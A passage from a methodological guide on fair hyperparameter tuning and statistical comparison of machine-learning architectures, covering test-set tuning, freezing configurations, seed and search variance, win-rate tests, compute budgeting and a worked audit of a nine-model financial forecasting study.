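| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The 18 changes of rank among 40 models therefore come from an unequal comparison, in which one model tuned on the test set was compared with others tuned on validation data. When every model was tuned on the test set, only two moved up, and the best model stayed the same on all five datasets. Each of the two swapped places with the model ranked next to it, and the accuracy gaps were 0.30 and 0.14 points, far less than the variation between repeats.

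The rankings held because choosing on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts. The gains were also modest, and in 35 of the 40 cases they were smaller than the standard deviation between repeats. The two rules picked the same configuration in nearly half of the repeats on CIFAR-10 and about one in eight on MRPC.

The gains did not carry over to new data. On a separate set of 2,000 images collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the configurations chosen on validation data averaged 86.16% accuracy and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%.

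#### What the result excuses

The study supports using an old results table in which every team tuned on the same public data to rank models, but not to predict their accuracy. It also gives researchers a fair way to compare a new model with such a table, by tuning the model the same way and saying so.

Comparing a new model tuned on the test set with baselines tuned on validation data is unfair, and the 18 changes of rank measure that unfairness. The researchers also cite a 2026 audit by Koleiev and colleagues, in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test set rose to the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

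The result also depends on every model having the same number of trials, in this case 30. A model with 300 trials would have had more chances to fit the quirks of the test data. Even with equal trials, the gains on RTE differed by up to 1.5 points between models, so closely matched models could still swap places. The rankings in the table are averages over 30 repeats. In a single repeat, choosing on the test set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 model pairs on average.

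The researchers used only random searches. A Bayesian search uses the test data more aggressively, as does a researcher who looks at test scores, changes the settings and tries again. The researchers note that they did not test either case, and they say they do not want to make tuning on test data normal. When a benchmark has only one public set with labels, a researcher can avoid the problem by setting aside part of the training data for validation.

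### What to freeze and how to record it

Once the rule has picked a configuration for every architecture, the researcher freezes the choice. This should happen before the first final training run and before anyone opens the test set. Freezing the hyperparameters alone leaves several ways to keep tuning, so the frozen record needs more:

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Every value for every architecture, including defaults that nobody changed |
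| Training length | The number of steps or epochs, or the exact stopping rule |
| Preprocessing | How the code scales, cleans and encodes the data, and which data it uses to fit those steps |
| Code | The version of the code, the libraries and the hardware |
| Final runs | The seeds, the datasets and the treatment of runs that fail |
| Analysis plan | The main metric, the statistical test and the result that would count as a win |

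Adding the validation data to the training data for the final runs is a reasonable use of scarce data, but it leaves no validation data for early stopping, so the training length must come from the search. If that length is set in epochs, the larger training set also increases the number of steps. With batches of 50 reviews, 20 epochs take 2,800 steps on 7,000 reviews and 3,400 steps on 8,500. Zaveri avoided this problem by giving every trial and every final run exactly 200 steps.

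Preprocessing choices can also be a form of unnoticed tuning. In *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) used the same preprocessing for all neural networks on a given dataset. On one dataset, preprocessing made the networks worse, so they switched to the raw data. Such a switch is harmless during the search if it applies to every architecture and is based only on validation scores, but after the freeze it would be retuning.

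If a researcher finds a bug after the freeze, the fair response is to fix it for every architecture it affects, repeat the final runs with the same seeds, and publish the results from before and after the fix.

#### A record that a reader can check

In a small example from outside neural network training, *A Biophysically-Inspired Feedback Controller for Multi-Class Cache Fairness* (Flax, 2026) compares rules for what a language-model server should keep in its cache. Each TPE search ran 100 trials and scored every configuration on seeds 0 and 1. Flax then evaluated the best configuration once on seeds 2 to 9, without retuning, and labelled the version of the code that produced the published numbers. Flax says the main claim holds only if scores on the tuning seeds and the new seeds agree to within one or two percentage points.

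A label like this lets a reader find the right code and repeat the runs, but it does not prove that Flax chose the configuration before seeing the results on the new seeds. Dates in a private code history are also weak proof, because the person who writes the history can set them. Posting a copy of the frozen record before the final runs start, on a public site that adds its own date, gives stronger evidence. A team that wants to keep its plans private can post only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, and release the file later so that anyone can check that the two match.

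### One configuration per dataset, per class or overall

Researchers who compare architectures on many datasets must decide how many of the datasets share a frozen configuration. Tabular researchers have usually tuned on each dataset separately. In 2021, Gorishniy and colleagues compared networks and tree methods on 11 datasets. They tuned most models with TPE on each dataset, kept the configuration with the best validation score, trained it with 15 different seeds and averaged the test scores. For a few models, they instead chose from lists of settings recommended in the models' original papers. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) still used the same procedure, with 100 trials for most methods and then 15 seeds.

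Tuning on every dataset takes a lot of compute. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) reports 756 searches of 100 trials, each followed by ten final runs. That makes 83,160 training runs, 91% of them for tuning.

Sharing a configuration across a dataset class saves most of that compute. Saidd compared nine architectures on 12 financial price series, which fall into three classes: cryptocurrencies, currency pairs and stock indices. For each class, Saidd tuned on one representative series (Bitcoin, the euro against the dollar, and the Dow Jones index) and applied the frozen configurations unchanged to the other three. With five trials per search, two forecast lengths and three final seeds, the options would have taken this many runs:

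| One configuration for each | Tuning trials | Final runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 1,080 | 648 | 1,728 |
| Class (Saidd's choice) | 270 | 648 | 918 |
| Architecture, for all series | 90 | 648 | 738 |

Sharing within a class nearly halved the total, and sharing across all classes would have saved only another 20%. With larger budgets per search, tuning takes a larger share of the total, so sharing saves more.

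Using one configuration per class across datasets puts architectures at a disadvantage if their best settings change from one dataset to the next. The effect can be large, as with the LSTM that Melis and colleagues ran with settings from another text corpus. An architecture that works well over a wide range of settings loses little. This tolerance is an advantage for readers who reuse published settings without tuning, and results from a shared configuration measure it. For readers who tune on their own data, those results underrate the more sensitive architectures.

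The choice of the representative also matters. Saidd reports that N-HiTS, a network that forecasts at several time scales, had the lowest error on the smaller cryptocurrencies. This may reflect a strength of its design, or it may be that settings tuned on Bitcoin transfer to the smaller coins better for N-HiTS than for the other models. Per-series rankings calculated afterwards cannot separate the two explanations.

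Spreading the search over the asset class is often better for the same compute. Instead of running 20 trials on Bitcoin, the researcher can train five configurations on each of the four cryptocurrencies and keep the one with the best average rank. This tests fewer configurations, but the winner has to work on more than one series.

#### Testing a shared configuration on other datasets

A researcher can measure the cost of sharing directly. Before the search, the researcher names one or two datasets in each class that the search will not use. After the freeze, the researcher also tunes every architecture separately on those datasets, with the same budget as the original search, and compares the two configurations on the test data. An invented result might look like this:

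| Test error on a dataset left out of the search | Shared configuration | Tuned on this dataset | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 12.3% | 11.4% | 0.9 |
| Transformer | 12.0% | 11.6% | 0.4 |

The Transformer leads by 0.3 points with the shared configurations, and the LSTM leads by 0.2 with separate tuning. The researcher should report both rows of scores and limit the claim to the tested case. Switching to the better configurations at this point would undo the freeze.

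Results on the representative datasets belong in a separate column because every architecture was tuned on those datasets, so the scores don't measure how well its settings transfer. Reusing settings on new data is less of a problem when it handicaps only the new method. Jin and Li tuned their method on one sequence of tasks and reused its settings on another, but they tuned the ordinary network's learning rate on the sequence used for the comparison. Because this favors the ordinary network, a win for their method is more convincing than it would be after equal tuning.

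### Two protocols that freeze before a confirmation run

In two studies from November 2026, the researchers were allowed to look at results and change their minds in one stage but not in a later one. One study reserves whole datasets for the later stage, and the other reserves seeds.

#### New datasets for the confirmation

Zaveri studied image classifiers that are trained on several kinds of images, called source domains, and then used on a kind they have never seen. The usual way to tune them is to score each configuration on held-out images from all the source domains together. Another way is to leave out one source domain at a time and score the classifier on it, which more closely resembles the real task. Zaveri asked whether a rule based on this second score picks better configurations.

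A first experiment found no consistent benefit. Zaveri then designed a new rule on two datasets, VLCS and Office-Home, while able to see the target results for all 64 candidate configurations. The rule keeps the 16 configurations with the best ordinary validation scores. From these, it picks the one whose average score on left-out domains, minus the standard deviation across those domains, is highest. This deliberately favours a stable configuration over the top-scoring one.

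Zaveri froze the rule and applied it to TerraIncognita and SVIRO, two datasets that were not used to design it and that together have 14 target domains. Selection used three training seeds, and the final runs used five different ones. The target runs started only after every selection was complete.

The frozen rule improved accuracy by 0.097 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It was more accurate than the ordinary rule on five target domains and less accurate on nine. In all 14 cases it picked a configuration with a better stability score than the ordinary rule's choice, as Zaveri had designed it to do, but the better score usually did not lead to better accuracy on the target. The frozen rule needed 7,584 training runs for its selections, compared with 2,688 for the ordinary rule.

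Selective reporting could have made the rule look better, since it gained 2.7 points on one target domain but lost 4.3 on another. Zaveri later compared nine stability-based rules with the ordinary one on all four datasets. The best gained 0.086 points on average, and none met Zaveri's conditions for a new confirmation test. Because these datasets had already been used, Zaveri labelled the comparison exploratory and kept the frozen result as the main one.

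In the confirmation results, choosing a stable configuration over the top one worked better when the stable configuration also ranked near the top. When the frozen rule chose a configuration ranked second to eighth by ordinary validation, it won five times and lost three. When it chose one ranked ninth to sixteenth, it lost all six times. Zaveri found this pattern only afterwards, so a rule that stops at rank eight would need its own test on new datasets.

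Zaveri defines "frozen" as a documented order of events, not a public registration, so readers have to trust the documentation.

#### New seeds for the confirmation

Jin and Li made every choice using seeds 0 to 4. They used a fixed rule to pick the valid setting with the best average score, both for their own method and for the ordinary networks, and they tuned the ordinary network's learning rate separately for each network size. They then froze the settings and ran each comparison once, on five seeds that they had not used for tuning.

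Before those runs they wrote down what would count as success. In one experiment, a trained network moves to a setting where some kinds of images are common, one is rare and others never return. Their method shrinks the network while it continues to learn. It had to meet two conditions, each judged by the end of a 95% interval:

- On the common images, accuracy may be at most 0.5 points lower than the ordinary network's.
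- The smaller network may use at most 75% of the ordinary network's compute.

With plain SGD and the largest of six size settings, the method was 0.31 points more accurate on the common images but used 77% of the compute. This fails the written rule. Without the rule, it would have been easy to present this result as a success or to raise the limit to 80%.

After seeing the first results, they added a third condition, which allows a loss of at most one point on the rare images. They disclose when they added it and use it to judge only a later version of the method, in which unused units become dormant instead of being removed. With the Adam optimiser and a middle size setting, the first version was 0.8 points better on the rare images on average, but it did not meet the condition because its interval, from −2.7 to +4.3, included losses of more than one point.

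Testing on new seeds does not correct for a benchmark that favours the method. Jin and Li chose the task sequence for tuning from six candidates, using only ordinary networks and rules written in advance. One rule required the ordinary network to get worse by at least one point along the sequence, which favours a method designed to prevent that decline. With SGD, none of the six candidates met this rule. On the chosen sequence, their method beat ordinary networks of matched size with Adam but not with SGD.

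## Training the frozen configurations with several seeds and comparing them

After freezing the configurations, the researcher retrains each one with several seeds and evaluates it on the test set for the first time. These runs show each configuration's average score and how much the score varies between seeds. They don't show how much the score would vary if another search had picked a different configuration, and that variation can be larger.

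### The final runs

The researcher trains every frozen configuration from scratch with seeds that the search never used, such as seeds 101 to 105 in the earlier example. Every architecture gets the same seeds, so runs with the same seed can share a data order or data split, which makes the comparison more precise.

Each trained network gets one test score, at an epoch specified in the frozen plan. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, used the accuracy after the last epoch and chose this measure before the analysis. *LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast automatic search for image-network designs. For some results it reports the best test accuracy over 600 epochs of final training, which means the epoch was chosen using the test set.

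A paper should report every run, including the bad ones. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of content moderation, followed a typical protocol, giving each setup the same random search over 18 configurations and repeating the best one with five seeds. One of its two models varied much more across seeds than the other, mainly because a few runs produced answers that couldn't be read as labels. Dropping those runs would have hidden a difference that matters to anyone training the model.

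Five seeds will often miss unusually bad runs. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained image classifiers and forecasting models with 100 seeds per experiment, for a total of 18,600 runs. Forecasting models had an average of 2.8 unusually bad runs per hundred, compared with 1.0 for image classifiers. At the forecasting rate, 87% of five-seed experiments would contain no bad runs, and in the rest a bad run would worsen the average.

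### What the spread over seeds measures

Huang trained three image architectures on three datasets, 50 times each. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points, and both extremes came from the same architecture on different datasets. A standard deviation taken from another paper is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it directly.

If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.5 points, the average of five runs has a standard error (the standard deviation of that average) of 0.5/√5 = 0.22 points. The gap between two such averages has a standard error of 0.32 points. Huang's formula multiplies this by 2.8 to estimate the smallest gap that an experiment will detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, which gives 0.9 points. An exact calculation for such small samples gives about 1.0.

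Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread across seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one.

All of this describes one frozen configuration. Suppose that if the researcher repeated the whole search many times, the true quality of the chosen configuration would vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The earlier example of architectures A and B implies about this much variation for a random search of 20 trials. The variance from the search adds to the variance of the five-seed mean, so the true standard error of the architecture's score is √(0.6² + 0.5²/5) = 0.64, almost three times the reported 0.22.

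| Final seeds | Reported standard error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Adding seeds shrinks the reported error towards zero, but the true error never falls below 0.60. If two equally good architectures each get one search and five seeds, a standard *t*-test will give a significant result in about 44% of experiments instead of the intended 5%.

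Someone choosing which of two frozen configurations to deploy only needs to account for variation between training runs. A claim about architectures tuned at a given budget also has to account for variation between searches.

*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) shows how a narrow spread across seeds can mislead. It compares a Transformer with a hierarchical model that reuses its weights. With three seeds, the losses had standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.009, while the gap between the models was about 0.2. But the paper also reports that in another experiment the hierarchical model's advantage depended partly on tuning the learning rate for each model, and it leaves a matched search to future work.

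### Where the variance comes from

The main source for this analysis is the 2021 paper by Bouthillier and colleagues, who measured how far each source of chance moves the test score. They studied five tasks:

- classifying CIFAR-10 photographs
- marking objects in images
- judging the sentiment of film reviews with BERT
- deciding with BERT whether one sentence follows from another (RTE)
- predicting which protein fragments bind to certain immune-system proteins

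They tested five sources of chance in training: the data sample, random data augmentation, starting weights, dropout and data order. For each source, they changed the seed 200 times and held everything else fixed. To isolate the effect of the hyperparameter search, they fixed all five and ran 20 independent searches of 200 trials with each of three methods: random search, Bayesian optimisation and grid search with slightly shifted grids.

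The sample of data produced the most variance. Starting weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as data order. The hyperparameter search produced, on average, as much variance as the starting weights. In most tasks the spread between searches stopped shrinking before 50 trials, so a longer search would not have removed it. The total variance mattered in practice because the average published improvement on these tasks was only about two standard deviations.

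#### The ideal estimator and the cheap one

Bouthillier and colleagues compare two ways of estimating an architecture's average score from *k* runs. The ideal estimator makes all random choices again for each run and repeats the hyperparameter search, which takes about *k* × T trainings with T trials per search. The second estimator tunes once and reuses the configuration for all *k* runs, which takes about *k* + T trainings. With 100 runs, the ideal estimator took 1,070 hours and the second took 21.

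The cheap estimator is less accurate because its runs share some of their luck. If a single run has variance V and any two runs have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

Only the first term goes to zero as *k* grows. In the earlier example, V = 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 and ρ = 0.36/0.61 = 0.59, so five runs give a variance of 0.41 and the same standard error of 0.64.

This is why it pays to randomise as many sources of chance as possible. It seems as if extra randomness should make the average less certain, but it makes the runs less alike, and luck that differs between runs cancels in the average. Bouthillier and colleagues measured how many ideal runs it would take to match 100 cheap ones:

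| What changes between the 100 cheap runs | Equivalent number of ideal runs |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 2 in the best case |
| Data split only | 2 to 10 |
| Everything except the search | 2 to 100 |

The range in the last row is wide because the tasks differ. The protein task reached 100, probably because its searches varied little. In other tasks, the search kept the low-compute estimator far from the ideal one, regardless of what else changed.

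Redrawing the data split after a single search puts old validation examples in the new test set, as described earlier. Getting both fresh splits and clean test data requires a separate search inside each split. If that takes too much compute, it is safer to keep the test set fixed, vary everything else and limit the claim to that test set.

#### What a fixed test set adds

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) splits the error of a test score into two parts. One part comes from which examples are in the test set, so every training run on a given split shares it. The other part changes with the random state. Retraining with new seeds averages out only this second part.

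In the example of 10,000 reviews, a network with 86% accuracy on 1,500 test reviews has a sampling error of √(0.86 × 0.14/1,500), or 0.9 points. Training the network with a hundred seeds would not reduce this error. Testing two architectures on the same reviews cancels much of it, but not all. If 150 of the reviews are classified correctly by only one of the two networks, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √150/1,500, or 0.8 points.

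Eve and colleagues found that averaging over 20 random splits could be as useful as having a test set up to 11 times larger. They also count the hyperparameter search as part of the method being tested, as long as it uses only the training part of each split.

#### Fixed or retuned hyperparameters

In *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested whether retuning adds to the spread in scores. On one dataset of simulated telescope signals, they combined ten training seeds with ten data seeds and ran a 500-trial random search for each of the 100 pairs, using a neural network and three tree methods. They compared the results with 50 runs at fixed hyperparameters and found a similar spread. For the neural network under changing training seeds, the gap between the best and worst score (on a scale where 1 is perfect) was 0.0061 with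 fixed hyperparameters and 0.0062 with retuned ones.

This is weak evidence that the search can be ignored. It covers one dataset, and 500 trials over a short list of options will find a near-best configuration almost every time, whereas the result of a 20-trial search depends much more on chance. The best-to-worst gap also depends on the number of runs, which differed between the two designs. When the training seed varied, retuning widened the interquartile range of the scores by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 for all three tree methods, but when the data seed varied, retuning narrowed it for all three.

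Newer work adds to the 2021 measurements but does not fully replicate them. Fregonara and colleagues, in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, come closest to the ideal estimator, since they repeated the data split and the search 30 times per model. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), which studies networks that provably resist small changes in their input, scored each configuration once during the search and then retrained the selected ones with three seeds. After retraining, some were worse than others on every measure that the search had balanced, so their scores during the search had been lucky.

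*The FID Lottery* (2026) found that some of the apparent seed noise in its experiments came from tuning. It trained one image generator with 25 seeds, and retraining moved the quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same network. Retuning the setting that controls how strongly the generator follows its instructions, separately for each trained network, halved the spread between seeds and moved eight of the 25 by five or more places in the ranking. A setting like this, which can be changed without retraining, can be tuned as part of the frozen procedure, provided that every architecture's networks are retuned in the same way on validation data.

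The largest source of variation depends on the task, so the researcher has to measure variation from both the data and the training run. Raste and colleagues agree with Bouthillier and colleagues that the data split matters more than the training seed. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where a pretrained model learned from additional text and answered a 1,000-item benchmark, the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of the test.

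### Comparing two architectures

The simplest analysis takes the difference within each pair of runs that share a seed. These are invented accuracies for two frozen configurations:

| Seed | Transformer | LSTM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 0.8 |
| 102 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 1.2 |
| 103 | 87.2 | 87.5 | −0.3 |
| 104 | 88.1 | 87.0 | 1.1 |
| 105 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 0.7 |

The average difference is 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.27. With five pairs, the 95% *t* interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side, from −0.04 to 1.44. The Transformer probably does better, but the data do not rule out a tie.

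A bootstrap interval does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. The researcher draws five differences from the five observed, with repeats allowed, and averages them. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Here it runs from about 0.2 to 1.1 and excludes zero. It is too narrow, because five values give little information about how bad the rare cases can be. The bootstrap is more trustworthy and most useful with 20 pairs or more. Coakley and Gundersen found that 59 of 94 score distributions in forecasting were not normal, compared with 12 of 28 in image classification.

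Pairing helps when the paired runs share something that affects both architectures. In one dataset studied by Raste and colleagues, all the algorithms had their lowest errors on the same three data splits and their highest on the same fourth split. Subtracting one architecture's error from the other's on the same split removes this shared effect. Pairing the starting weights of an LSTM and a Transformer doesn't help, though Bouthillier and colleagues note that it does no harm.

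#### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend asking how often A would beat B in a single pair of runs, written P(A > B). The estimate is the share of pairs that A wins. In the table the Transformer wins four of five, or 0.8. Fregonara and colleagues count a tie as half a win. A bootstrap over the pairs gives an interval, and the rule for declaring A better has two conditions:

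- The lower end of the interval is above 0.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.
- The upper end is above a threshold for a meaningful lead, which they set at 0.75.

The condition on the upper end of the interval is easy to meet. If A wins 21 of 29 pairs, its estimated win rate is 0.72, with an interval from about 0.55 to 0.86, so A passes even though the estimate is below 0.75. The condition rules out leads that the data show to be small, but meeting it doesn't show that a lead is large.

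They tested this rule in simulations with 50 runs per method against two common alternatives:

| Rule | Wrongly declares a winner | Misses a real lead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages, requiring a typical published gain | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

To choose the number of runs, they use a formula by Noether. With error rates α for false alarms and β for misses, and z(p) for the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, it is

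N ≥ [(z(1 − α) − z(β)) / (√6 × (0.5 − γ))]²

With both error rates at 5%, the numerator is 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29. For γ = 0.75, the result is 28.9, so 29 runs are needed.

| P(A > B) to detect | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 181 |
| 0.55 | 722 |

Noether derived this formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins only within pairs uses less information, so 29 pairs would detect a probability of 0.75 only about 83% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 40 pairs.

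With only five pairs, a two-sided test that uses only signs or ranks can never reach significance at the 5% level. Even if A wins all five, the chance of so one-sided a result between equal architectures is 2 in 32, or 6.25%. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk, uses such a test with five cross-validation folds as pairs, then corrects for multiple comparisons. An exact version of that test could not find a significant difference between any two of its models, however large the difference.

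The meaning of P(A > B) depends on what the researcher repeats. With one search per architecture, training with 29 seeds shows how often one frozen configuration beats another. Under the earlier assumptions of standard deviations of 0.5 points across seeds and 0.6 across searches, one of two equally good architectures would have a frozen configuration with a true win rate above 0.75 in 57% of experiments. Gandhi and colleagues repeated the search itself, running 24 pairs of searches with and without one step of their method. The version with the step reached higher validation accuracy in 19 pairs. If the two versions were equally good, a given version would win 19 or more pairs about 0.3% of the time.

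A model can also win most comparisons but have a lower average score. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews. XLM-RoBERTa won roughly 70–85% of single-split comparisons, but BERT had a slightly higher mean because XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed badly. Researchers should report both the win rate and the mean, and which matters more depends on whether the user can retrain after a failure.

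Huang tried to get more precision from the same runs by adjusting for early validation loss. With 50 runs, the adjusted intervals for the gap ranged from 1% wider to 9% narrower. With ten runs, they were wider in all nine comparisons, so the method is of little use in an experiment with five seeds.

### Comparing over several datasets

Raw scores are hard to average across datasets because the errors on one dataset may be ten times those on another. Rank tests avoid this problem. For two architectures, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the per-dataset differences in score by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same architecture. For three or more, the Friedman test ranks all the architectures on each dataset and tests whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain.

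In both tests the sample size is the number of datasets. Additional seeds make each dataset's difference more precise but add no datasets. Suppose the true lead of one architecture varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and seed noise adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.7 to each paired difference. With four datasets and ten seeds each, the standard error of the average lead is √(1.0²/4 + 0.7²/40) = 0.51. Treating all 40 differences as independent gives 0.19, which is too small. The right procedure is to average the seeds within each dataset and then test the four averages.

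Four datasets are too few for a rank test to detect a difference between architectures. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine learning papers typically use three to five, and point to a 2017 method by Dror and colleagues that tests each dataset separately, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts an architecture only if it wins on every dataset. This method works better than rank tests when there are few datasets, but worse when there are many. Datasets that share one frozen configuration are also all affected by how lucky its search was, so ten currency pairs tuned together provide less evidence than ten unrelated datasets.

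The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of architectures, and nine architectures make 36 pairs. The Holm correction sorts the 36 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first that is not below its threshold.

### Dividing a fixed compute budget

Suppose a researcher has enough compute for 120 training runs for each of two architectures. The table uses the earlier example, with random search, a quality spread of 0.8 points between configurations, total noise of 0.6 points during the search, and seed noise of 0.5 points in the final runs. The middle column gives the true quality of the chosen configuration, in points above an average configuration.

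| Use of 120 runs per architecture | Expected quality | Standard error of the gap between architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 search of 115 trials, 5 final seeds | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 1 search of 100 trials, 20 final seeds | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 3 searches of 35 trials, 5 seeds each | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| 5 searches of 20 trials, 4 seeds each | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 10 searches of 10 trials, 2 seeds each | 1.0 | 0.31 |

Moving 15 runs from the search to the final seeds changes almost nothing. Splitting the search into five short ones halves the error of the comparison but lowers the quality of the networks by 0.4 points. Five short searches are therefore the better choice for finding out which architecture is better at 20 trials, and a single long search is better for finding one good network.

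Architectures may rank differently after 100 trials than after ten, so the researcher should fix the search length first, then repeat the search as often as compute allows. With random search, the same 100 trials can be analyzed as one long search or five short ones, but the researcher has to choose which before seeing the scores.

When a search has T trials, training about √(T × seed variance / search variance) final seeds per search gives the most precision for the compute. With 20 trials and the figures above, that is √(20 × 0.25/0.36), or about four seeds. Longer searches justify more seeds because each seed is then a smaller share of the total compute.

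Most of this is impractical for very large models. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) compares four optimisers on language models, and one run of its 772-million-weight model takes 120,000 steps. It repeats runs with different seeds only on a 125-million-weight model, where three seeds gave standard deviations of at most 0.006 in loss, against gaps of 0.018 and 0.032 between its own method and two rivals. This is a sensible use of limited compute, but it assumes that the larger model varies no more than the smaller one, and it doesn't measure variation due to luck in tuning. A researcher who can run only one search should say that the error bars cover only training seeds.

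### What the report must state

- **Budget:** the trials and GPU-hours that each architecture used, including pilot, failed and pruned trials and any reruns.
- **Search:** the method, library version and sampler seeds, the full search space for each architecture with any later changes, and the number of independent searches.
- **Selection:** the validation data, the metric, the rule for picking a configuration and the date of the freeze.
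- **Configurations:** every frozen value for every architecture, and which datasets share it.
- **Final runs:** the list of seeds, what changed between runs, and how many runs failed and how the averages treat them.
- **Test set:** how often anyone scored a network on it, and at which epoch.
- **Scores:** the result of every final run, in a table or a file, alongside the averages.
- **Error bars:** whether they show a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval, and whether they cover seeds, data splits, searches or datasets.
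- **Comparison:** the size of the gap with its interval, the share of pairs won, the test, the unit it treats as independent, and the correction for multiple comparisons.
- **Claim:** whether it concerns the frozen configurations or the architectures tuned at the stated budget.

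## A published protocol checked step by step: nine forecasting models in 918 runs

Saidd's comparison of nine financial forecasting architectures follows the usual protocol, from giving each architecture an equal tuning budget to using new seeds for the final runs. The study reports its search ranges, frozen settings and results, so a reader can check most of its steps.

### The design

Each network reads a stretch of hourly prices and trading volumes and predicts the closing price for every hour up to a horizon. For the 4-hour horizon it sees the previous 24 hours, and for the 24-hour horizon the previous 96. Each of the three asset classes (cryptocurrencies, currency pairs and stock indices) has four assets. Saidd keeps the latest 30,000 hourly windows of each and splits them in time order, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The runs then go as follows:

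1. For every combination of architecture, class and horizon, Optuna's TPE runs five trials of up to 50 epochs on the class's representative asset (Bitcoin, the euro or the Dow Jones). The seed is always 42. This makes 9 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 270 runs.
2. The configuration with the lowest validation error becomes the frozen configuration for that class and horizon.
3. Each frozen configuration trains for up to 100 epochs on all four assets of its class, with seeds 123, 456 and 789. This makes 9 × 12 × 2 × 3 = 648 runs.
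4. The networks are ranked by test error on each of the 24 pairs of asset and horizon.

Much of this is good practice. Data scaling uses only training prices, the final seeds differ from the tuning seed, and nobody retuned after the freeze.

### The results

Five of the nine architectures have come up already: PatchTST, iTransformer, DLinear, N-HiTS and the LSTM. ModernTCN is a convolutional network with long filters, and TimesNet folds a series into a grid according to its strongest cycles. Autoformer and TimeXer are Transformers. Autoformer is built to find repeating cycles, and TimeXer handles the target series separately from the other inputs.

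The error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The last three columns show how much higher each network's average error is than ModernTCN's.

| | Mean rank | First places (of 24) | Cryptocurrencies | Currencies | Indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.33 | 18 | – | – | – |
| PatchTST | 2.00 | 3 | 0.07% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| iTransformer | 3.67 | 0 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
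| TimeXer | 4.29 | 0 | 1.2% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| DLinear | 4.96 | 0 | 2.8% | 16% | 12% |
| N-HiTS | 5.25 | 3 | 12% | 115% | 22% |
| TimesNet | 7.71 | 0 | 12% | 94% | 56% |
| Autoformer | 7.83 | 0 | 69% | 88% | 62% |
| LSTM | 7.96 | 0 | 7.6 times | 33 times | 14 times |

Saidd averages raw price errors within each class, so the assets with the largest prices dominate the percentages. Bitcoin supplies about 93% of ModernTCN's cryptocurrency figure. The currency column mostly reflects errors on the yen, since a dollar costs well over 100 yen while the other three rates are close to 1. The ranks avoid this problem because they compare the networks on one asset and horizon at a time.

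ModernTCN's lead extends beyond the three representative assets used for tuning. It came first in five of six cases on those assets and in 13 of 18 on the other nine. Most of the cases it lost were on cryptocurrencies.

Saidd also divides the variation in error among architecture, training seed and a remainder. With errors for each asset and horizon put on a common scale, seeds account for 0.04% of the variation and architecture for 48%, or 68% without the LSTM. On raw prices the architecture share is 99.9%, but Saidd attributes that mainly to the LSTM's very large errors.

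The small seed share shows that retraining would not close the gap between Autoformer and ModernTCN. It is little help in ranking the top models, because the total variance includes the gaps between the best and worst networks. On Bitcoin at 4 hours, PatchTST beat ModernTCN by 731.05 to 731.63, and a seed effect far too small to register in the overall breakdown could reverse that order. The architecture share also includes luck in the hyperparameter search, because each architecture entered the final runs with configurations from a single search. Rerunning frozen configurations does not measure this variance separately.

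### Five trials, and probably the same five each time

Optuna's TPE sampler chooses its first ten trials at random by default, so a five-trial search with that setting is entirely random. Saidd mentions two startup trials, but only for the pruner. If that number also applied to the sampler, TPE would have guided three trials per search, with a single good configuration to learn from.

If every search restarts from seed 42, each architecture is tested with the same five random configurations for Bitcoin, the euro and the Dow Jones, at both horizons. The 270 search runs would then cover only 45 different configurations, each tried six times.

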